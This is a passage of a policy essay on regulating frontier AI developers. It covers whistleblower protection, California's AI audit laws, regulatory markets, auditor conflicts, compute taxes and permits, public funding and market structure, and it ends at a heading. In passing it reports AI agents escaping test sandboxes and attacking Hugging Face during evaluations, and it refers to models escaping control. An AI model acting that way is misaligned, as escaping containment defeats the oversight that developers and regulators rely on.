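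SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a suspected breach of the law. This leaves a gap, because dangerous AI tests are often legal. SB 53 also excludes contractors and former employees, although they may have less to fear from the company and so be more willing to talk. Connecticut has passed a law that is narrower than California's and, according to Tam, focuses on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

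Companies can also discourage disclosure by contract. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. In its lawsuit, California accuses the company of still discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

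Even a fully protected employee may stay quiet for financial reasons. Staff with shares worth millions lose money if their warning delays a stock-market listing. US securities law addresses a similar problem by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects in large cases. SB 53 offers no reward, and copying the securities rule would not help much, because 30 per cent of a $1 million fine is only $300,000. Rewards large enough to offset losses on shares would require much larger fines.

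### California's two audit laws

Auditors can inspect AI developers on a schedule, without waiting for an employee to come forward. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

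Her law, AB 1405, governs anyone who audits whether an AI system's internal controls comply with California law. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a higher and optional status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that show the state they can assess AI risks. Mondaq's comparison of the two laws and the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought some deadlines forward, give these terms:

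| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must an auditor take part? | Yes, from January 2029 | No |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No |
| What the auditor has to show | Independence, and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards | Expertise in assessing AI risks |
| What the state has to do | Open a public register by December 1, 2027 | Publish criteria for applicants by May 1, 2027 |
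| What happens to a bad auditor | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of the status |

AB 1405's rules on independence are fairly strict. An auditor may not have a financial or business interest likely to impair its judgement, or review its own earlier work. It may not assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. But the 12-month rule applies only to past jobs, and an auditor's staff might hope to work for the developer later. AI safety experts change employers often. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball contributed to *Trust but Verify*, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and Ball has joined OpenAI.

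Because neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, both depend on developers wanting an audit. Economists have a theory, called unravelling, of why they might. The safest developer publishes its audit to stand out. Investors then assume that the silent companies are worse than average, so the next safest publishes too, and so on until only the most dangerous stays silent. Unravelling happens only if investors know that a company could have had an audit, believe the audits they read, and care about the results. A reliable auditor gives investors reason to believe an audit, but cannot make them care about harm to strangers.

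SB 813 adds a legal incentive for companies to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

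The legal benefit of passing an audit is safer if it is modest, because a careless developer might pass. In the two-developer example, a fast developer whose victims win half their cases expects to pay 30, which is enough to make it careful. If passing an audit reduced the victims' chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent, the developer would expect to pay only 24, and speed would be profitable again. A court can avoid this by asking what the auditor tested. For example, an audit of office data security should not help a developer whose agent broke out of a sandbox.

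The legislature also considered a stronger public role. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version of SB 813 that would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding ones. Under the law Newsom signed, the Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies as a verifier, and the verifiers use their own methods and metrics.

### Regulatory markets

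Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious role for private checkers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them fast enough. In a regulatory market, private regulators write the detailed rules, and the government regulates the regulators:

1. The government sets the outcomes that it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and makes every developer buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.
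2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer chooses a regulator, pays it, and accepts its rules and inspections.
4. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the same outcomes.
5. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

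Unlike an ordinary auditor, which checks a company against someone else's rules, a private regulator writes its own and can change them as soon as it learns of a new danger. The scheme also differs from self-regulation, because the government sets the required outcomes and a lenient regulator can lose its licence. Developers still decide what to build, and several regulators write the detailed rules.

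A government can judge private regulators by outcomes only if it can measure those outcomes. It can measure frequent harms, such as chatbots giving out private data, but disasters are so rare that it has almost nothing to count. Suppose a private regulator oversees ten developers for ten years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year. There will probably be no disaster. But a lax regulator that let that chance rise to 1 in 100 would still have a clean record more than a third of the time. The government would have to judge regulators by more common events that it believes are related to disasters, such as agents escaping from tests.

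Competition between regulators can also weaken oversight, because a developer may choose the regulator that demands least and a regulator that wants clients may demand little. How the government pays regulators can reduce this problem or make it worse. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to compare two ways of paying them. A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" rewards all regulators except those the government finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

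Bounties can fail badly because developers adjust to the regulator they face. In an invented example, a thorough regulator catches 80 per cent of unsafe developers, a cursory one catches 30 per cent, and being thorough costs 3 more per client. If the fine is 50, moving fast costs a developer an expected 40 under the thorough regulator, so it is careful, but only 15 under the cursory one, so it moves fast.

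If the government pays a bounty of 10 per catch, the thorough regulator loses 3 per client, because it has deterred all its clients from breaches and has nobody to catch. The cursory regulator catches 30 per cent of its unsafe clients and earns 3 per client. Private regulators that copy whoever is more profitable will therefore become cursory. Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough regulator receives the full 10 and keeps 7 after its extra cost of 3. The cursory regulator misses 70 per cent of its clients' breaches and keeps only 3 if the government discovers every miss.

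With these figures, thoroughness is more profitable as long as the government discovers more than three in seven misses. But the government needs enough expertise of its own to do that, and the proposal's main attraction was that it would need less expertise. Bova and colleagues warn that governments could easily choose incentives that defeat the purpose of a regulatory market.

California's verifiers resemble private regulators in some ways, because the state decides who qualifies and lets them use their own methods. But SB 813 doesn't require anyone to use them and sets no outcomes for them to achieve, so it lacks the parts of private regulation that would put pressure on a reluctant developer.

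### When the audited company pays

A private auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to report less than it finds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

Auditors with no legal right to see a model need the developer's goodwill, even if the developer doesn't pay them. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

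The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must have an annual pollution audit and each used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The remaining plants chose and paid their auditors as before.

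Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

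If auditors of AI developers hid as many violations as auditors in Gujarat did under the old system, they would report only about one in eight. With a fine of 50, the expected penalty for a violation would then be about 6. Reducing false passes by 80 per cent would raise it to about 41, well above the 25 that a developer gains from speed, provided that regulators fined every violation the auditors reported.

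The trial is a limited guide to auditing AI. Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the trial cannot show which change mattered most. Engineers can also measure a chimney's smoke against a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of how likely an agent is to escape, so two competent, honest teams may reach different answers. Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients. If only two or three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, each will work with the same few developers year after year and still have reasons to please them.

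The final step, the response, can also fail, as it did in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that doubled the regulator's inspection rate for a random group of plants, which then complied only slightly more. The extra inspections found many small violations, but the regulator reserved its harsh penalties for extreme ones, so the added information changed little.

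### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared, while someone who works inside it might have seen the message board in May. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

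Both commitments are voluntary, so each company can narrow or end the evaluators' access. Six technology companies also accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord later that month, but NPR notes that the agreement is not binding. A bill in Congress would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters.

How much an embedded evaluator can discover depends on the terms of its access. Testing the public version of a model reveals little about an internal version without safeguards. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal why it did something, and reading the logs of earlier tests may reveal incidents that staff missed or ignored. An evaluator must also be able to question staff without a manager present and report its findings to someone outside the company.

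Earlier evaluations gave outsiders only some of these things. METR's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) says OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which week METR and Redwood Research would analyse. An embedded evaluator under similar restrictions would see more than an annual auditor but would still be unable to warn the public.

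Working inside a company also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Those who work alongside the engineers every day may come to share the engineers' view of which risks are acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same danger with the inspectors it stations at power plants, so it moves them to other sites after several years. But its inspectors are government employees with a legal right to be there, and the plant's owner cannot remove them.

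Newsom's executive order of September 18 told state officials to study whether California should give private evaluators a similar position by requiring large frontier developers to host verification organisations on site for periodic audits and evaluations. It also told them to study independent checks on the documents that developers must file, a verified way to shut models down, and a broader definition of reportable incidents. The order set a deadline of November 16 for their answers.

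### The recommendations of November 2026

The Government Operations Agency answered with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the governor's office announced on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Hadfield was one of four outside experts on the panel. The report's proposals would move California's voluntary system much closer to a regulatory market. The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed verification organisations would turn them into tests. These organisations would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

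If the auditor who finds 80 per cent of breaches and reports half had to pass on every finding unredacted, the expected penalty from a fine of 50 would rise from 20 to 40, and both developers would choose care. An auditor could still avoid finding breaches. To partly address this, the panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them, CalMatters reports. Assignment is the most important idea that the Gujarat trial tested. It would also remove the developers' choice of regulator, which Clark and Hadfield relied on to keep costs down and methods improving. That loss is probably worth accepting, because there are so few developers and so much is at stake if an auditor is lenient.

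Other proposals address gaps in SB 53. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident. Whistleblower protection would cover contractors and former employees. Developers would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give regulators information about the pace of development that incident reports can't provide.

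A surcharge on auditors' fees would help to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Under a voluntary system, the surcharge would discourage the audits the state wants. If audits were compulsory, developers could not avoid the surcharge by skipping them, but they would have a reason to seek cheaper audits unless the state fixed the price.

The most forceful proposal would let officials order a model's immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News reports that the order would take effect before court review, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. With those limits, the power resembles grounding an unsafe aircraft, because the state would stop one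 model without choosing what gets built next. The panel also recommends allowing the government to limit the use of AI to design AI. That would bring the state closer to deciding how companies develop their systems, especially if it negotiated a different limit with each company instead of publishing one for everyone.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's support for independent evaluation.

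## Taxes, tradable permits and public money

Governments have far more practice at collecting taxes than at auditing AI developers. A tax or a permit can make risky work more expensive before any accident happens, and public money can reward careful developers. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that taxes also have a political advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while a large minority in the Senate can block most other bills.

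### A tax equal to the harm

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities that harm bystanders. The tax on each unit of the activity equals the harm that one more unit does to other people, so whoever carries out the activity has to count that harm among their own costs.

In the two-developer example, each fast developer does 60 of harm to outsiders on average, so the tax on speed would be 60. Strictly, it should be 75, because a fast developer also does 15 of damage to its rival. A developer gains only 25 from speed, so both would choose care. A tax of 30 would have the same effect, but to choose that figure a government would need to know roughly how much developers gain from speed, whereas it could set a tax of 60 from an estimate of the harm alone.

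The tax also avoids two weaknesses of liability, because nobody has to trace an accident to its source and even a judgment-proof developer can usually afford 60 in advance. But the tax office has to know which developers are fast. It cannot observe speed directly, so it has to tax something it can measure.

### What to tax

Computing power is the easiest thing to charge for. Christoph (2026) points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies already record it and bill for it by the hour. Suppose both developers use the same amount, whether they are careful or fast, and the government charges each of them 30 for it.

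| A developer's payoff after the charge | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 10 | −35 |
| It is fast | 35 | −10 |

A developer still gains 25 by choosing speed, so the charge does not reward care. It may reduce development, because two fast developers now lose 10 each and one might give up.

A flat charge on computing power can even penalise careful developers. If monitoring like OpenAI's raised a careful developer's total use by 20 per cent, that developer would pay 36 and a fast one 30, and the gain from speed would rise to 31. The charge also falls on safety research, which needs chips too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research.

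The government could exempt safety research from the tax, but developers would then have a reason to relabel other work as safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addresses the same problem in a different scheme, which might require developers to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that hid capability research in that share would pay for all of it and give the benefit to its competitors. The government could attach the same publication requirement to a tax exemption.

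The effect of a compute tax also depends on whether the government taxes chips or their use. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht credits this distinction to the economists Korinek and Lockwood. A developer that has paid an annual tax on its chips pays no extra tax to run one more dangerous test on them, whereas a tax on use applies to every test.

A tax on large training runs would spare ordinary businesses that use AI. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide which models may pose systemic risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using such a threshold to select models for closer inspection, but calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Developers could also avoid the tax by splitting a run or stopping just below the threshold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, which a tax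 on training would not have made more expensive.

Taxes on deployment apply to what customers buy. They might be a percentage of revenue or a charge per token, the small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Faivre and Cen note that such taxes largely miss the training of new models. They would also miss internal tests such as ExploitGym runs, because no customer pays for them.

A tax on profits reduces the value of winning. If the government took half of each developer's profit and refunded half of any loss, every payoff in the example would halve, and a developer would gain 12.5 from speed instead of 25. No tax rate below 100 per cent would by itself make care the better choice, but the tax would reduce the penalty needed to do so. However, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently make no profit and so pay no federal corporate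 income tax.

A tax on measured risk would come closest to Pigou's idea. Christoph proposes charging for computing power at a rate that depends on independent evaluations of each developer's safeguards. If the standard charge were 30, with a careful developer paying 15 and a fast one paying 45, speed would cost an extra 30 and both developers would choose care. As with insurance premiums, mistakes shrink the difference, and speed would again be more profitable if the evaluators misjudged more than one developer in twelve.

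Nobody can yet measure risk that well. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests estimating it roughly from a model's training compute, adjusted for its autonomy and reach into other systems. Bank regulators use comparable estimates to decide how much capital a bank needs. The proposal sensibly sets a minimum score for reach, so that a powerful model in a sandbox does not count as harmless. But it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so that score would not rise if every developer's agents became more autonomous together.

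Risk scores also give officials more discretion. The AI Futures Project prefers limits based on assessed risk if a government can run them well, but warns that a hostile government could use them to punish a particular company. A flat charge on computing power is less precise but harder to abuse in this way.

### Price or quantity

A government can issue a fixed number of tradable permits instead of setting a price. Each permit might allow a company to use a certain amount of computing power. The government can auction the permits or give them away. Even a free permit discourages use, because a company that uses it gives up the money it could have made by selling it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) presents a model in which a permit price that doubles the cost of computing cuts a company's use by 29 per cent, under one of the values the model allows for the company's returns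 to computing.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a tax is better than a cap. The choice matters when the government does not know how much the activity is worth to companies. If the government knew everything, the two would be equally good, since it could choose the tax that led to the quantity it wanted.

Suppose that developers value their first unit of computing power at either 120 or 160, with equal probability, and each further unit at 1 less than the one before. Every unit does 40 of harm to outsiders. Developers should therefore stop when a unit is worth only 40 to them, which is after 80 units in the first case and 120 in the second. A tax of 40 per unit makes them stop at the right point in both cases. A cap of 100 units allows 20 too many in the first case and 20 too few in the second, and society loses 200 either way.

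Now suppose that every unit beyond the hundredth does 1,000 of harm, perhaps because models trained with that much computing power can escape control. With a tax of 40, developers who place the higher value on computing still use 120 units. The last 20 are worth about 1,000 to them in total but do 20,000 of harm. The cap prevents this. The government could instead raise the tax to 1,000 on each unit beyond the hundredth, but that would have the same effect as a cap.

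Weitzman's test compares two slopes. Let *v* be the rate at which the value of an extra unit falls as developers use more (1 in the example), and *h* the rate at which the harm from an extra unit rises. If the value is uncertain with variance *σ*², the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

*σ*² × (*v* − *h*) / (2*v*²).

A tax is better when *v* is larger than *h*, and a cap is better when *h* is larger. When harm is constant (*h* = 0) and *σ*² is 400, the formula gives 200.

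Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold for frontier AI is, so the case for a cap depends on being able to locate it roughly, or on believing that the harm beyond it is enormous. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 400 units, the expected harm from an extra unit rises by 2.4 with each unit, and a cap is still better. If it could be anywhere between 0 and 4,000, that increase is only 0.24, and a tax is better unless the disaster would be much worse than assumed here.

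The cap would also need regular revision, because developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for responding to US restrictions on chip exports by finding cheaper ways to build strong models. Such advances help if the goal is to save electricity, but they gradually make a cap on computing power ineffective at limiting capabilities.

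Another difficulty with permits is that developers in a race may buy them to block rivals. Suppose the government in the two-developer example sold a single permit to be fast. The buyer would end with 65 and its rival with −5, so each developer would bid up to 70 for it. But being the only fast developer is worth just 25 more than when both are careful. The other 45 is the value of keeping the permit from the rival. In a market with a handful of developers, a high permit price could therefore be a sign of hoarding.

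### Sulphur dioxide

The best-known evidence for tradable permits comes from American power stations. In 1990 Congress set up a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The market covered the dirtiest plants from 1995 and most others from 2000. A plant needed one permit for each ton it emitted, could save spare permits for later years, and received most of its permits free.

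The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the results in 2013. Power stations' emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, from about 16 million tons a year to about 10 million, although the stations produced 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Estimates of the cost savings, compared with rules dictating each plant's methods, ranged from 15 to 90 per cent. Railway deregulation also contributed to these results by making low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to transport.

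Conditions for trading were unusually good. Instruments in the chimneys measured the gas continuously, so the government did not have to rely on estimates or on the companies' word. The fine for each excess ton, $2,000 and rising with inflation, was usually far more than the price of a permit. Plant owners already knew how to cut emissions, by fitting scrubbers or buying different coal. There were hundreds of plants, and none could move abroad.

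AI harm has no unit that regulators could tax or trade as they can a ton of sulphur dioxide. A regulator can count the operations a chip performs, but the count does not distinguish a monitored test from an unmonitored one. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm". There are also few frontier developers to trade permits, and they can rent chips in other countries.

Christoph's own evidence is the European carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price collapsed. After they tightened the cap, the emissions it covered eventually fell roughly 47 per cent below their starting level, though subsidies for renewable energy and a long recession also contributed. Regulators had years to correct their mistake because carbon dioxide causes damage gradually, but they might not have that chance with an AI model that escapes control.

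### What governments have adopted

Virginia, the state with the most data centres, enacted the first US tax on data centres' electricity use on June 29, 2026, according to *Va. Has Nation's First Electricity Tax On Data Centers* (Koklanaris, 2026). Federal politicians have introduced several bills, which are described in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Permits for computing power have only been proposed.

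| Measure | What it charges for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in data centres, until July 2028 | Law |
| Representative Salinas's bill | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in data centres above 1 megawatt | Bill |
| Representative Casar's bill | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, whichever raises more; the rates rise with unemployment | Bill |
| Senator Wyden's plan | Data-centre operators' gross receipts | Draft |
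| Senator Sanders's bill | A one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in shares | Bill |
| Christoph's permits | Computing power for high-stakes training runs, weighted by risk | Proposal |
| Bornstein and Bedi's permits | Computing power for serving customers, to save energy | Proposal |

Only Christoph's scheme would charge a careful developer less than a careless one. The bills are mainly about jobs, communities and public revenue. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models. That tax is likewise meant to share out the gains from AI.

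Virginia's tax is too small to change much. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million. If the tax raises more than $600 million in a year, the state returns the excess to the companies, so National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* treats it as a way to balance the budget rather than a deterrent. Legislators also kept a sales-tax exemption for data centres that costs the state an estimated $1.9 billion a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). That is about three times as much as the state can keep from the new tax.

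The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) objects that automation creates jobs through lower prices and higher spending. This responds to proposals to tax AI to protect employment, but it does not address a tax meant to reduce accidents. A tax on computing power could also drive investment overseas, whatever its purpose. According to Leddy, analysts at the Tax Foundation warn that ending tax breaks for US data centres could have this effect.

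A small tax could still improve safety if the government spent the proceeds on oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at most $10 million for 2026. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, so 1 per cent of the revenue would more than cover that budget. Her bill would instead spend the money on things like housing, public land and infrastructure.

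### Paying for care

Public money already influences AI developers and their suppliers, mostly by rewarding them for building more. Ramzanali counts $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ohio expected its data-centre tax exemption to cost $136 million in 2026 but lost $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*.

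Governments could attach conditions to tax breaks. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Warner's bill would stop companies from writing off the cost of an AI data centre immediately unless the building has a high rating for environmental design. A safety certificate could work the same way, with an outside body checking that the developer had earned it. But Faivre and Cen warn that developers may learn to pass whatever test earns them a tax exemption without becoming much safer.

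Purchasing conditions reward careful developers with government business. The government requires the seller to take certain precautions, and it can inspect records during the contract and withhold payment if the seller breaks the terms. A developer could take those precautions only with the version it sells to the government, so the conditions would have to cover its internal tests as well. The contract must also be valuable enough to make care worthwhile. In the two-developer example, if both developers are careful and the government picks one of them at random, the contract has to bring in a profit of more than 50, because each developer has only an even chance of winning it.

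Research grants pay for work before anybody knows whether it will succeed. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund that offers money and computing power for alignment research. Governments can also offer researchers time on public computing facilities. Funders check progress through reports and publications, but they can rarely tell a lack of effort from bad luck. A company may also use a grant for work it would have done anyway, or describe capability research as safety research. Requiring companies to publish their results reduces what they gain from mislabelling research in this way.

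Prizes pay only for results, so the organisers need a reliable test. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had one for its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 with a first prize of $4 million. The organisers planted flaws in real software and counted how many each team's AI system found and repaired. In the final, the teams together found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 61 per cent. The organisers of an alignment prize could similarly train a hidden goal into a model and ask teams to find it. But teams might get good at finding planted goals and still miss those that arise by accident.

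An advance commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if somebody develops one that meets a specification. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received the money only for doses that countries ordered, which gave them a reason to make a useful vaccine. This is only moderate evidence that advance commitments can lead companies to invent new technology, because suitable vaccines were already close to completion.

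A government could make the same offer for a tool that stops agents from leaving a sandbox, and pay for each month that a developer keeps it running. Outside hackers could test whether it works. Companies would have an incentive to lobby for a specification that suited their own product, or to build a tool that defeated only the official attacks, so the testers would need to keep inventing new attacks. Cheaper precautions would reduce the incentive to rush but not remove it. In the two-developer example, care costs 10, so a tool that made it free would cut the gain from speed from 25 to 15, and the developers would still choose speed unless there was a further penalty or reward.

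## Market structure and control of chips and cloud computing

How much a developer gains from speed also depends on its market. In the two-developer example, if only one developer is fast, it takes 80 of a prize worth 100, but that share would change with more rivals, a longer lead or more demanding customers. Competition law can influence all three, but legislators wrote it mainly to protect customers from monopolies, and it protects bystanders from accidents only indirectly.

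### When competition makes developers careful

Customers can punish a careless developer only if they can switch to a careful one, so they can't punish a monopolist this way. In the example, if customers move business worth more than 25 from a fast developer to a careful rival, both developers choose care, just as they would under a penalty of that size. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* suggests that professional bodies and large buyers can organise this pressure. For instance, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members judge unsafe.

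*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model and *m* competing firms pay it a subscription to build products on that model. Each firm invests *k* in the safety of its product, and the provider invests *n* in the safety of the underlying model. Each product then has a combined safety level of *k* + *n*^ρ, where ρ determines how much safety the provider's spending yields.

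Rivalry leads the firms to invest more in safety than they would if everyone coordinated to maximise the industry's profits. But it also lowers their profits, which limits what they can invest. The model provider's spending on safety improves every firm's product at once, so it becomes more worthwhile as the number of firms grows. The firms respond by spending less, though not by enough to reduce the combined level. Subscription fees raise both safety investment and the provider's profits, so a price war among model developers could make every product built on their models less safe.

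This kind of competition promotes only the kinds of safety that help sell a product, such as keeping a customer's data private. It mostly discourages precautions that protect only people who aren't customers, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report found limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

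### Few developers or many

A monopoly ends the race between developers but leaves the externality in place, because the developer doesn't bear the harm it does to outsiders. With no rivals, it would keep the whole prize of 100 either way. If care reduced its payoff by 10 and speed reduced it by 15 through accidents, it would choose care. If care reduced its payoff by 20 instead, it would choose speed, even though speed does 60 of harm to outsiders on average.

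A concentrated market has real advantages. A developer with a long lead can take an extra month for testing, at least until its rivals catch up. In most formal models, additional competitors make a race more dangerous. Three companies can also agree on a testing standard more easily than thirty.

The same few companies can also use safety rules to keep others out. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates, among the effects of concentration. It also lists the systemic risk created when many businesses use the same model and share its faults.

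Nobody knows what number of developers is safest. A government that penalises careless conduct has less need to know this, although it may have to raise the penalty as more developers enter the market.

### Who supplies and owns the developers

Nvidia's competitors in AI chips include AMD and a partnership between Google and Broadcom, but most of them, like Nvidia, depend on a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make their most advanced designs. Developers rent much of their computing power from a few cloud companies. In the UK, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each have about 40 per cent of the cloud market and Google has 10 per cent, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

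Cloud companies also sell AI developers' models. Anthropic made 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Anthropic told investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute".

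The figures for stakes in Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* and describe ownership after the company's stock-market listing. The figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from AI Central.

| Supplier | Stake in a frontier developer | Other ties to that developer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic | Computing power, sales, competing models |
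| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | Computing power, sales, competing models |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI | Rights to its intellectual property until 2032, a share of its revenue until 2030 |

Amazon's stake in Anthropic would reach 23.8 per cent if it turned all its convertible notes, a type of loan, into shares. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can use them to order Anthropic to speed up or slow down.

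Owning part of a rival still weakens the incentive to race. In the two-developer example, a developer that switches from care to speed lowers its rival's payoff by 45. If it owned 13.7 per cent of that rival, it would bear about 6 of this loss, and its gain from switching would fall from 25 to 19. Removing the incentive entirely would take a 56 per cent stake, and with a stake that large the two would hardly be competitors.

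Long-term supply contracts discourage AI developers from delaying products. By early 2026 Anthropic's commitments exceeded $417 billion and covered 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at about $65 billion, less than a sixth of that sum. A developer that has reserved this much capacity needs fast-growing sales to pay for it. It could pause training and use the chips to serve customers, but if it delayed a product, it would owe the same amount and earn less.

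### Merger review and exclusive deals

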